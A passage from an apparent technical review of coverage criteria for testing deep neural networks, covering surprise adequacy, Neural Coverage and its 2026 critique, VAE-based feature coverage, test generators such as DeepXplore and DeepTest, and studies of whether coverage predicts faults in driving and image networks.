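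Surprise scores also vary with randomness in training. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, trained the same digit-recognition network 100 times with the same design and data. The likelihood version's score for detecting adversarial examples ranged from 88% to 96%. They advise averaging over several trained copies, which would take a lot of computation for a large driving network. The nearest-neighbour version varied less, and they cut its computing time by up to 97%.

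### Neural Coverage

A tester using surprise coverage must choose a layer, an upper bound and a number of buckets. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, tried to remove these choices. Their criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), appeared at a software engineering conference in 2023. They set out eight requirements for a good criterion:

1. It describes each neuron's output as a continuous value, not as "covered" or "uncovered".
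2. It takes account of correlations between neurons.
3. It reflects how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed.
4. It responds to where those outputs are dense or sparse.
5. It can use information from the training data.
6. Computers can calculate it with fast matrix operations.
7. Adding a new test costs little extra computation.
8. It has no settings for the tester to choose.

By their assessment, none of twelve earlier criteria met all eight and NLC did, though it helps that they wrote the list themselves.

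NLC starts from variance, the average squared distance of a neuron's outputs from their mean. For two neurons it uses covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. For a layer l with m neurons, testers add up the absolute values of every entry in the covariance matrix and divide by the number of entries:

NLC(l) = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

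The diagonal entries, where i = j, are the variances. The score for the network is the sum over its layers.

For the three road images, the second layer's covariance matrix is:

| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.027 | −0.060 | 0 |
| E | −0.060 | 0.144 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The absolute values add up to 0.291, and dividing by 9 gives 0.032. The same calculation for the first layer gives 0.252, so NLC for the whole network is 0.284.

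To test whether NLC measures variety, Yuan and colleagues compared a standard test set of 10,000 small photographs with two artificial sets, one of 10,000 images and one of 100,000. They made both artificial sets by adding faint random noise to copies of just 100 photographs. They reasoned that a good criterion should score the real photographs highest. On one network, k-multisection coverage (with k = 10) rose by 9 percentage points for the real photographs and by 40 or more for both artificial sets. NLC rose by 1.03 for the real photographs, 0.47 for the larger artificial set and 0.05 for the smaller.

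Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the criteria respond to failures. Adversarial examples raised NLC more than the ordinary test set did, but the same was true of boundary coverage, strong-activation coverage and nearest-neighbour surprise coverage. So they made another 1,000 images, altered in similar ways but without changing the network's answers. With one of the two alteration methods, boundary and strong-activation coverage still rose more for these harmless images than for the whole test set. With the other method, nearest-neighbour surprise coverage did. NLC rose less for the harmless images in every comparison. They concluded that the older criteria respond to how unusual the images are, while NLC tracks how well they reveal faults.

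### The 2026 criticism of NLC

In a 2026 review, Kim and colleagues dispute both the mathematics and the experiments. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had proposed surprise adequacy, one of the criteria that NLC was supposed to outperform. They therefore have a stake in the dispute, but anyone can check the mathematics.

In their main example, adding tests at +5 and −5 to tests at +10 and −10 lowers a neuron's variance from 100 to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues prevent such drops by updating the score only when a test raises it, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. To measure this effect, Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times. The lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on three networks for small photographs, and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on three networks for ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection. A manager comparing two suppliers' test suites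 couldn't rely much on a difference of that size.

NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell from a score of 0.284 whether the three road images are nearly enough or far too few. In Yuan and colleagues' results, standard test sets raised NLC by 1.03 on one network and by 20,327.5 on another. They responded that network coverage isn't directly comparable with code coverage, and that testers should simply try to raise it. They also suggested that when the variance stops rising, the tests have generally explored nearly all of the network's behaviour. But under their update rule, the variance may also stop rising because a few extreme early tests prevent later ones from counting, as in the example with ±10 and ±5.

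Another problem with adding up the layers is that one layer can dominate the total. In the six-neuron network, the first layer supplies 89% of the total, mainly because its activations are on a larger scale. Kim and colleagues found that in real networks the last layer alone supplied over 89% of NLC in every case. They recommend reporting each layer separately.

Adding up the absolute values in a covariance matrix also loses the pattern of correlations. Kim and colleagues give two matrices for three neurons, each with variances of 4. In one, neighbouring neurons have covariances of 1. In the other, the first and third neurons have a covariance of 2 and the middle one is independent. The absolute values add up to 16 in both. The reviewers suggest using the determinant instead, which measures the volume that the outputs spread over and is 56 for the first matrix and 48 for the second. They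 admit that this is slower to compute and wouldn't fix NLC's other defects. It would also add a new defect, because the determinant is zero if any neuron never varies, so neuron F would reduce the second layer's score to zero whatever D and E did.

The review argues more broadly that coverage, diversity and the power to reveal faults are different things. A suite containing only adversarial examples may expose many failures while leaving ordinary driving untested, so it need not score higher on coverage than a broad set of ordinary images. Similarly, a suite of very different rare cases can be diverse and still miss most of what a car encounters every day. Yuan and colleagues assumed in their experiments that the more diverse or more fault-revealing suite must have higher coverage, so agreement with their expected ranking doesn't show that NLC measures coverage.

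Kim and colleagues also challenged the expected rankings. They built 101 "mutants", networks with deliberately planted development mistakes, and counted how many each test set exposed. The ordinary test set exposed 44, and images with harmless adversarial alterations exposed 46, although Yuan and colleagues had assumed the altered images were weaker. The difference is small, and the comparison also seems to differ from the original, in which the altered set was only a tenth the size of the ordinary one. Kim and colleagues' point about diversity is better supported. When they made noisy copies of 100 well-chosen or randomly chosen photographs, the average pattern of activations stayed very close to that of the full test set. It moved much further away when all 100 photographs came from one cluster of similar images. Measured by the network's activations, noisy copies of a small set are therefore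 not always much less varied than the full test set.

Both sides agree that NLC can be used to guide test generation. Yuan and colleagues reported that a test generator guided by NLC triggered more errors than generators guided by the other criteria, and Kim and colleagues accept that part of the study as properly designed. Guiding a generator only requires deciding whether each new image is worth keeping, so the criterion doesn't need a maximum value.

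### Counting combinations of image features

Surprise and NLC both change when developers retrain the network. Black-box criteria avoid this by measuring the test images without using the internals of the network under test. But a photograph has too many possible pixel combinations to list, so testers first need a short description of each image.

They get it from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks trained together on a collection of images. The encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, called latent features, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, proposed dividing each feature into ranges and counting the combinations that a test suite reaches. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, developed this into manifold combination coverage. With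 d features and k ranges for each, it is

MCC(T) = (combinations of ranges that at least one test in T reaches) / kᵈ

Each range holds an equal share of the training images. If a VAE happened to learn one feature for brightness and another for how sharply the road bends, three ranges for each feature would give nine combinations. The three road images could cover at most three of them, or 33%. The tester might then see that the suite has no sharp bend in bright light.

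The decoder can turn a missing combination into an image. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, Byun and colleagues left out every 2 and 6. The remaining digits covered 34 of 100 combinations, and decoding some of the missing ones produced 2s and 6s. Such images are easier to act on than a report that a particular neuron never activated. However, nobody controls which features the VAE learns, and they may not match anything an engineer would name.

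The number of combinations also grows very quickly with the number of features. In their main experiments, Byun and colleagues used seven features with five or six ranges each, which gives 78,125 or 279,936 combinations. They limited the suites to 10,000 tests, so coverage could not exceed 12.8% with five ranges or 3.6% with six. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa's input distribution coverage (2023) also uses a VAE, but it counts combinations of only some of the features at a time because testing the full set isn't practical (*TEASMA*, 2023). With seven features and five ranges each, taking two features at a time gives only 525 combinations, and each image covers 21 of them.

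### Do feature combinations find failures?

Byun and colleagues tested nine networks: three for digits, three for small photographs and three that predict a steering angle from a dashboard camera. They went through a large pool of images in random order and kept an image only if it raised coverage under a given criterion. They then calculated the share of kept images on which the network failed.

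| Networks | Random selection | Manifold coverage | Surprise coverage (nearest neighbour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 11–12% | 7–8% | 15–27% |
| Steering | 16–17% | 31–65% | Does not apply |

For photographs, manifold coverage did about as well as random selection. It did much better on steering, the task closest to a self-driving vehicle. But the steering images, unlike the photographs, came from different conditions from the training data, and Byun and colleagues think this favoured criteria that reward novelty. A vehicle will also meet new conditions, so the result is still encouraging, but it is based on three networks and one pool of images.

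Choosing the images on which the network was least certain worked better still. For the steering networks, 56% to 78% of those images caused failures. When the images also had to raise manifold coverage, the share fell to between 31% and 69%. But ranking by uncertainty doesn't show how much of the range of inputs a suite has tested. Manifold coverage was better at keeping a suite balanced. On the steering task, its suites matched the training data's mix of steering angles more closely than random suites did.

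Kim and colleagues report in their 2026 review that input distribution coverage correlates strongly with fault detection and complements criteria based on activations.

All these results depend on the VAE. Byun and colleagues used VAEs with 13 to 38 million parameters, while the networks under test had at most about a million. They chose the number of features and ranges partly to fit their budget and did not study how other choices would change the results. More features would capture finer differences between images but multiply the combinations. Because a VAE learns to reconstruct whole images, it could represent the sky and road surface well but have no feature for a distant pedestrian, who occupies very few pixels.

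The training data also limits the list. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) uses a trained VAE to reject unsuitable test images, since the VAE assigns a higher probability to images like its training data. Input distribution coverage likewise counts only images that resemble the VAE's training data, so a generator can't raise its score with meaningless pictures. But if the training data contains no overturned lorries, the VAE may treat a real photograph of one as unsuitable, and the test suite can reach full coverage without it.

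## Do generators that raise neuron coverage find real errors in driving networks?

A test generator makes new images by altering existing ones. Guo and colleagues describe how it can use coverage to select which images to alter again.

A typical generator repeats five steps:

1. Take a seed, usually a photograph that the network handles correctly.
2. Alter it, for example by darkening it, rotating it or adding fog.
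3. Run the altered image through the network and check whether coverage has risen.
4. If it has, keep the image and perhaps alter it again. If not, discard it and try another alteration.
5. Decide whether the network's output is wrong, and save the image if so.

In the six-neuron example, only neuron F was uncovered at a threshold of 0. A generator would keep the first altered image that activates F. After that, coverage could no longer guide the generator.

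Step 5 is difficult because an image the program has just made has no recorded right answer. One solution is to give the image to several networks trained for the same task. If they disagree, at least one must be wrong, though the disagreement doesn't show which. This method misses any mistake that all the networks share. The other solution is to change the image in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, and require the output to stay roughly the same. For example, a car should steer round a bend much the same way if the picture is slightly darker. This needs only one network, but somebody has to decide which changes are harmless and how much the output may vary.

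### DeepXplore

Pei and colleagues used the first method. Their generator, DeepXplore, starts from an image on which the networks agree and picks one network at random. It then changes the image in small steps that increase this quantity:

Σ Fₖ(x) − λ₁Fⱼ(x) + λ₂fₙ(x)

Fⱼ is the chosen network's confidence in the original answer, and the sum adds up the other networks' confidence in it. Increasing the first two terms therefore pushes the chosen network's answer away from the others'. In the last term, fₙ is the activation of a neuron that no image has covered yet, so increasing it raises coverage. The weight λ₂ sets how much coverage counts, and setting it to zero removes coverage from the objective.

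Users can limit the changes DeepXplore makes to keep the images plausible. It can make the whole picture lighter or darker, cover part of it with a rectangle, or add small black specks like dirt on a lens. For their main counts, Pei and colleagues allowed only lighting changes.

Pei and colleagues used DeepXplore to test three variants of the DAVE-2 steering network, with 2,000 road images as seeds for each. It found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 images on which the networks disagreed. Across all their datasets, the generated images covered 34.4% more neurons on average than the same number of randomly picked test images. Pei and colleagues think independently built networks are unlikely to make the same mistake, but that is less reassuring here because all three driving networks were versions of one design and learned from the same recordings.

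### DeepTest

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) used the second method on Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public steering competition. It altered dashboard images in nine ways: brightness, contrast, blur, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, fog and rain.

They first made 7,000 images by applying single alterations to 100 seed images. They then ran a guided search that applied two random alterations at a time, kept an image only if it raised neuron coverage, and reused successful alterations on later images. It produced 254 images for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo. The table shows neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.2. Rambo has three parts. The Chauffeur row omits that model's second part, which combines information from successive images.

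| Network | 100 seeds | 7,000 images, one alteration each | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur (image part) | 46% | 75% | 88% |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% |
| Rambo, part 1 | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| Rambo, part 2 | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| Rambo, part 3 | 97% | 97% | 98% |

A few hundred guided images covered more neurons than 7,000 unguided ones. But only the guided images combined several alterations, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of guidance from that of combining alterations.

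### How much steering error counts as an error?

Tian and colleagues could have required exactly the same steering angle before and after an alteration, but a car can safely take a bend at slightly different angles. They instead accepted the network's output if

(human angle − network's angle on the altered image)² ≤ λ × MSE

The human angle is the driver's steering angle when the camera recorded the original image, so DeepTest has a known answer for that image but not for the altered one. MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images, and λ sets the tolerance.

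On their scale, 1 is the maximum steering angle of 25 degrees. Chauffeur's MSE is 0.06, so at λ = 5 its steering angle can differ from the driver's by 25 × √(5 × 0.06), or about 14 degrees, before the image counts as an error. The table gives this tolerance for Chauffeur and the number of errors in all three networks.

| λ | Tolerance for Chauffeur | Single alterations | Fog | Rain | Guided search | Total |
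|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6° | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 | 39,690 |
| 3 | 11° | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 | 10,279 |
| 5 | 14° | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 | 6,339 |
| 10 | 19° | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 | 3,464 |

Tian and colleagues reported 6,339 errors at a tolerance of λ = 5. Other defensible tolerances would have given six times as many or about half as many. Most of the errors at λ = 5 are probably genuine, because the angles are so far off. The researchers looked through the images and judged only 130 of these errors to be false alarms.

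The rule also makes it hard to compare networks, because a network that steers badly on ordinary images has a higher MSE and so gets a wider tolerance. Epoch, the least accurate of the three networks, had 393 errors, while Rambo, the most accurate, had 4,854.

The coverage-guided search found only 820 of the 6,339 errors (13%). Fog and rain effects, which Tian and colleagues added without using coverage to choose the images, account for 82%. Rambo's failures in fog account for 4,112 of the errors. Rambo may be bad at steering in artificial fog, in which case all 4,112 could come from one fault.

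### Longer searches with other criteria

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, ran a similar loop for 24 hours at a time on seven image classifiers, none of them for driving. They tried six criteria as guides, including their own bottom-k coverage, which counts the least active neurons in each layer. To keep the pictures recognisable, DeepHunter can move, scale, shear or rotate each one only once, and it limits the total change to the pixels across repeated alterations.

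| Guide | Average coverage before | Average coverage after | Images that caused errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 28.3% | 33.9% | 19,500 |
| k-multisection | 28.8% | 75.8% | 34,600 |
| Boundary | 0.4% | 10.8% | 49,000 |
| Strong-activation | 0.2% | 12.3% | 49,400 |
| Top-k | 41.4% | 45.6% | 49,500 |
| Bottom-k | 28.2% | 32.2% | 54,200 |

All six guides raised their own coverage figure, but the size of the rise had little relation to the number of errors found. Bottom-k found the most errors although its coverage rose by only 4 percentage points, while k-multisection found the second fewest with a rise of 47 points.

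The generator found the fewest errors when guided by neuron coverage, and on one network, ResNet-20, it found none. Coverage stopped rising after 24 batches of images, so the generator kept no new images and went on making single alterations to the old ones. Those changes were too mild to cause an error. A generator that ignored coverage could have kept altering its own output. But Xie and colleagues didn't compare guided with unguided search in any of their four research questions, so their results don't show how well such a generator would have done.

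### Did coverage do the work?

Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore with and without its coverage term on networks that read handwritten digits. In three trials with 2,000 seeds each, the term raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements between networks by 10% to 14%. In a separate test on the driving networks, raising the coverage term's weight, λ₂, from 0.5 to 3 increased the average time to the first disagreement from 0.56 to 0.74 seconds.

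The DeepXplore paper argues that coverage is meant to find more varied errors, not more errors. That is a reasonable aim, since finding the same error a thousand times is of little use. As evidence, the paper reports that the average distance between each generated image and its seed, summed over all the pixels, rose by 7% to 30%. But DeepXplore could only make these images lighter or darker, so a larger distance means a bigger change in brightness and doesn't show that the networks went wrong in more ways.

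Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, offer another explanation for the early success. Coverage criteria divide a network's possible activations into many small regions. In the paper's preliminary experiments, adversarial examples turned up throughout these regions, while natural images were very sparse. A program that searches for wrong answers will therefore find some in almost any region, and coverage will rise as it searches. The researchers conclude that the reported success more likely came from the search for wrong answers than from high coverage.

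This explanation fits DeepXplore well, because two of its three terms push the networks to disagree. It fits DeepTest less well, because DeepTest picks its alterations at random and doesn't search for wrong answers, though the alterations are difficult for a driving network to handle.

### Raising coverage on purpose

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea more directly. The researchers took two standard methods for making adversarial examples and added a term that rewards even activation across a layer, which tends to activate neurons that would otherwise stay inactive. By changing the term's weight, they could aim for more or less coverage. They made 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks, including two versions of DAVE-2.

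With the weight at zero, the altered images fooled the networks 65% of the time on average. This fell to 53% at a weight of 1 and to 35% at the highest weight, 100,000.

They also calculated how neuron coverage correlated with three properties of a test suite, for different networks, methods and thresholds. They counted a correlation of at least 0.7 as strong.

| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
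|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fool the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images look | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the predictions are spread | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

They measured naturalness with two automatic scores that researchers normally use to judge computer-generated pictures. The last row covers skewed predictions. Each suite started with the same number of images from every class, but some classes activate more neurons than others, so raising coverage pushed the altered images towards those classes. A steering network tested this way might face many more images that make it turn one way than the other.

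For the two driving networks, the correlation between coverage and errors never exceeded 0.30 and was mostly negative or close to zero. Harel-Canada and colleagues divided the steering range into two-degree bands and compared the bands, so even a small change in angle could count as an error. This is much stricter than DeepTest's 14 degrees.

Two things limit what these results show. Giving a search a second goal usually makes it worse at the first, so some of the fall from 65% to 35% might have happened with any extra term. The added term also didn't raise coverage consistently. On the standard DAVE-2 network, it raised average coverage at a threshold of 0 but lowered it by 16%, relative to the original images, at a threshold of 0.75. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective when generating tests, though they don't claim it is useless, and the evidence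 for that warning is good.

### Does retraining on the images help?

Defenders of these generators can point out that the errors are real regardless of how the program found them. DAVE-2 turned towards the guardrail when the picture got darker, and its developers would want to know that. They can also retrain the network with the failing images added.

Pei and colleagues added 100 generated images to the training data of three digit networks. Accuracy improved by 1% to 3% more than with 100 adversarial or randomly selected images. Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch on foggy and rainy images, and its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. Its error on ordinary images also fell slightly, from 0.10 to 0.09. This is good evidence for retraining on altered images, but it doesn't support choosing them by coverage, because the foggy and rainy images were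 picked at random.

To find out whether coverage helps, researchers need to retrain one network on images chosen using coverage and another on images chosen without it. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) did this in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* for a German project on perception for automated driving. They used YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around objects, to find people in crowded scenes.

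The network was trained on 10,000 images, and another 5,000 were set aside as seeds. Some altered images had ordinary changes, such as to brightness, sharpness or position, and others were adversarial. An altered image counted as a bug if the network's detection score was at most 60% of its score on the original (30% in a stricter version). For some of the retrained networks, the altered image also had to have higher coverage than the original, measured by neuron coverage, boundary coverage, strong-activation coverage, or boundary and strong-activation coverage together.

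The table shows how much the average detection score improved over the original network, in percent.

| Retrained on | Tested on | With coverage condition | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alterations | Clean images | 26.3 | 25.9 |
| Ordinary alterations | Adversarial images | 60.3 | 63.5 |
| Ordinary alterations | Corrupted images | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| Adversarial alterations | Clean images | 26.4 | 27.2 |
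| Adversarial alterations | Adversarial images | 63.5 | 67.2 |
| Adversarial alterations | Corrupted images | 35.9 | 36.4 |

Retraining helped a great deal, but adding the coverage condition did not improve the results. The networks retrained without it did slightly better in five of the six comparisons, though those differences are too small to show that coverage does harm. The two networks retrained on ordinary alterations without the condition differed only in the cut-off for a bug, yet their results on adversarial images were ten points apart. The coverage condition can also only reduce the number of images that qualify, so the networks retrained with it may have had fewer new images to learn from.

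Some of the improvement on clean images probably came from having more photographs, because the researchers added the original seeds along with the altered copies. Both groups got the original seeds, so this doesn't affect the comparison much.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues also found that neuron coverage can be lower on images that the network handles worse. At a threshold of 0.25, clean test images covered 64.8% of neurons and corrupted versions covered 63.7%, although the network's detection score fell from 43% on the clean images to 25% on the corrupted ones. A generator that selects images for higher neuron coverage would have been unlikely to favor the corrupted ones.

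Another 2022 study, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated earlier work on retraining and reached a similar result. Retraining on images that raised coverage improved networks no more than retraining on images that left it unchanged. Coverage-driven generators were also less effective than gradient-based methods, which calculate directly how to change an image to make the network fail. However, adversarial training with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven generators had found, so these generators may reveal weaknesses that this standard defence leaves in place.

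### Would random alteration do as well?

The fairest test of coverage guidance is to run the same generator with and without the coverage check, from the same seeds and for the same time. Pei and colleagues' digit trials and Harel-Canada and colleagues' test suites come close to this, and both found fewer errors when coverage had more weight.

DeepTest's results look better, but some of the errors may not be real. Its guided search made 1,339 images, and if the 820 errors are among these, about 61% of the images caused one. But each guided image combined at least two alterations, and some combinations may have changed the correct steering angle. Tian and colleagues allowed for this with single alterations by leaving out of the count any, such as a large rotation, that made the steering much worse overall. They couldn't apply this filter to the combinations. Random combinations, also unfiltered,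 might have caused errors just as often.

There is better evidence for some other criteria. Byun and colleagues' manifold coverage found more failures in steering networks than random selection did, and Kim and colleagues, who otherwise reject NLC, accept that it worked as a guide for generating tests. Neither criterion counts neurons above a threshold, so these results don't support neuron coverage. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) cites several studies suggesting that neuron coverage may not be effective for generating tests for networks that make a series of decisions, as a driving system must.

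Better image generators could fix the problem of unnatural pictures. Tian and colleagues made their fog and rain with Photoshop filters. A later tool called DeepRoad used a generative adversarial network, which learns from real photographs, to redraw road scenes in rain or snow. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that it found new errors without using coverage. Diffusion models, which build a picture step by step out of random noise, can make such scenes even more convincing. More realistic pictures would make the errors more believable, but would not show that coverage had helped to find them. To show that, researchers would have to compare runs with and without the coverage check and count distinct faults instead of images, since many of the 4,112 failures in the same artificial fog could come from the same fault.

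## Do test sets with higher neural-network coverage reveal more faults?

Even if coverage is a poor guide for generating images, it could still be a good way to grade a finished test suite. Suppose a developer has two collections of road images and can afford to label only one. If the collection with higher coverage tends to expose more faults, the developer should label that one. Several groups have tested whether higher coverage goes with more exposed faults, much as Inozemtseva and Holmes tested code coverage on Java programs.

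### What a fair comparison needs

A larger suite covers more items and finds more faults, even if coverage and faults are unrelated. Suppose that a network has 20 faults, and that any road image has a 0.1% chance of covering a given item on the list and, independently, a 0.2% chance of revealing a given fault. The averages are then:

| Images in the suite | Coverage | Faults revealed |
|---|---|---|
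| 100 | 10% | 3.6 |
| 500 | 39% | 12.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 17.3 |

Coverage ranks these three suites correctly, but only because it reflects their size. It would be useless for predicting which of several 500-image suites reveals more faults.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, found that adding ordinary photographs to a test set raised coverage slightly more than adding adversarial examples did. They ran 5,000 small photographs through the image classifier ResNet-20 and got a k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 63.8%, and adding 5,000 ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.5%. Earlier researchers had taken rises like the first as evidence that coverage responds to adversarial examples.

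In the debate about Java programs, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues objected to holding test-suite size fixed, because programmers don't write tests to reach a set number. The objection is weaker for images, because the labelling budget often determines how many test images there are.

The suites should also contain natural inputs, meaning unaltered images like those the system receives in use. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* compared valid and invalid generated images across eight networks, three generators and four coverage criteria. In 72% of cases, the invalid images reached coverage at least as high as the valid ones, so a high score may come from images that a car's camera would never take.

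Researchers should count distinct faults, not just failures. A suite with a hundred tests of cyclists at dusk might produce a hundred failures from one fault, and so reveal fewer faults than a suite with only three failures that each have a different cause.

### Coverage and distinct faults

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) met all three conditions in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. They tested six combinations of network and dataset: LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 on handwritten digits, LeNet-4 on pictures of clothes, another LeNet-5 on photographed house numbers, and ResNet20 and a 12-layer network on small photographs of subjects such as deer and trucks.

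To estimate how many faults each network had, they grouped its mistakes:

1. They ran all the training and test images through the network and collected those it got wrong.
2. They described each of these images with 512 numbers from VGG-16, a separate network trained on millions of photographs. They added the image's correct class and the wrong class that the network had given it.
3. They compressed these descriptions to fewer dimensions and used a clustering program to find dense groups of similar mistakes. They discarded mistakes that fitted no group.

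Each group of mistakes counted as one fault, and the networks had between 85 and 187 faults each. LeNet-5's 9,270 mistakes on the digits formed 85 groups, so counting individual mistakes would have counted each fault about a hundred times on average.

To check that the errors in a group share a cause, they retrained two of the networks, each time adding 85% of the images from one of that network's ten largest groups to the training data. On average, the two networks then got 67% and 69% of the group's held-out images right, after getting all of them wrong before. They also got 28% and 30% of the images in other groups right. The groups are therefore meaningful but not completely separate. Some of the improvement on other groups may simply come from retraining, because a retrained network doesn't repeat every mistake of the old one.

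The researchers then drew 60 random suites at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. For each size, they calculated how closely the ranking by coverage matched the ranking by number of faults revealed. With six networks, five sizes and seven criteria, they obtained 210 correlations. The table shows how many were positive and statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Criterion | Significant positive correlations, out of 30 |
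|---|---|
| k-multisection | 5 |
| Top-k | 4 |
| Surprise coverage (likelihood) | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary | 2 |
| Strong-activation | 2 |
| Surprise coverage (nearest neighbour) | 0 |

In total, 18 out of 210 passed. About five would have passed by chance if coverage were unrelated to faults, so there may be a weak relationship, but it is too unreliable to use. For LeNet-1, strong-activation coverage had a correlation with faults of −0.28 in suites of 100 images and +0.27 in suites of 200, both statistically significant.

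### Geometric diversity

The same experiment included a measure that did much better. Geometric diversity ignores the network under test and measures how different the images are from one another. Testers describe each image with features from VGG-16, rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1, and put the results in a matrix V with one row per image. The diversity of a suite S is

GD(S) = det(V Vᵀ)

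This is the square of the volume that the rows span. With two images and two features, it is the square of an area. Images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1, while two nearly identical images with features (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) have a diversity of only 0.01. Two identical images give zero, so testers have to remove duplicates first. The suite also can't have more images than features, because the determinant would then always be zero.

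Geometric diversity had a significant positive correlation with faults in all 30 cases. A simpler diversity measure, which combines the standard deviations of the features, had one in 10 of the 30. Geometric diversity was also three to five times faster to calculate than surprise coverage, and testers can use it on a supplier's network without access to the network's internals.

The relationship is consistent but weak. On four of the six networks, the correlations were between 0.25 and 0.39, so diversity accounted for at most about 15% of the variation in the suites' rankings. For a developer choosing between two suites of equal size, the more diverse one is the better choice on average, but it will often reveal fewer faults than the other.

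The experiment may also favour diversity because it uses VGG-16 features both to measure diversity and to group mistakes into faults. A suite that is spread out in those features may land in more groups almost by construction. Aghababaeyan and colleagues recognised a version of this problem, so they grouped all the test images, whether classified correctly or not, and checked whether suites that reached more of these groups also revealed more faults. They found no significant positive correlation in eight tests on two networks. This result eases the concern, but using a different network to define the faults would be a better check. In preliminary experiments, they had also found no significant correlation between diversity and the share of wrong answers. They reasonably attribute this to counting the same faults repeatedly, but it means that the case for diversity depends entirely on grouping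 mistakes into faults.

Their digit networks were also unusually inaccurate. Their LeNet-5 misclassified 12% of the digits, compared with 1.3% for the LeNet-5 used by Chen, Yan and colleagues. Researchers can study many mistakes in a weak network, but a developer testing a nearly finished product will have far fewer, and they may be of a different kind.

### Two steering networks

Chen, Yan and colleagues ran a larger experiment, which took more than six months of computing. It included nine combinations of network and data. Two were for driving and used the steering networks DAVE-2 and Chauffeur with public recordings from the online school Udacity. For each test, they made 500 random suites of 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs and compared coverage with the share of inputs that the network got wrong. They didn't group the mistakes into faults.

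With 1,000 natural inputs per suite, they calculated 61 correlations. Of these, 45 were not statistically significant, 13 were weakly positive and 3 were negative. None reached 0.4, their threshold for a moderate correlation.

They suggest that natural mistakes were too rare for the suites to differ much. This is a good explanation for LeNet-5, which would get about 13 digits wrong in a suite of 1,000, give or take 4. It is less convincing for VGG-19, which got 35% of its photographs wrong but whose highest correlation was only 0.19.

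A better explanation may be that random suites from the same pool are too similar. VGG-19 would get about 353 photographs wrong in a typical suite of 1,000, and most suites would be within 15 of that number, so coverage would have to reflect very small differences. Recordings from two cities, or from summer and winter, might differ much more in both coverage and errors. The experiment shows that coverage can't rank nearly equivalent suites, but not whether it could rank very different ones.

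Chen, Yan and colleagues also mixed natural inputs with altered ones, randomly varying the altered share from almost none to almost all. For the driving networks, the alterations blocked part of the picture or changed the lighting. The table shows the correlation between coverage and the share of wrong answers.

| Network and images | Neuron coverage | k-multisection | Strong-activation | Surprise coverage (likelihood) |
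|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, natural only | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| DAVE-2, some partly blocked | 0.20 | −0.01 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| DAVE-2, some with changed lighting | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.65 | 0.95 |
| Chauffeur, natural only | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chauffeur, some partly blocked | 0.28 | −0.89 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Chauffeur, some with changed lighting | −0.06 | −0.96 | 0.16 | 0.69 |

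The neuron criteria had no consistent relationship with the number of errors. For DAVE-2, the suites with the most errors tended to have the lowest neuron coverage when the lighting changed, but slightly higher coverage when part of the picture was missing. A tester who didn't know which kind of image was in the suite couldn't tell whether a high score meant more errors or fewer.

More complicated neuron criteria may not solve this. Sign-sign coverage counts pairs of neurons that switch together. In a smaller test on one image classifier, it had a correlation of −0.54 with the share of adversarial examples.

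Li and colleagues had already found no correlation between neuron-based coverage and the number of natural inputs that a network got wrong. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) says that its results "clearly falsify" those experiments, but it measures coverage of inputs rather than neurons, by comparing which combinations of input values are present in one set of natural data and missing from another. That may well be a better measure, but its success wouldn't show that Li and colleagues were wrong about neuron-based coverage.

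### Why the studies disagree about surprise coverage

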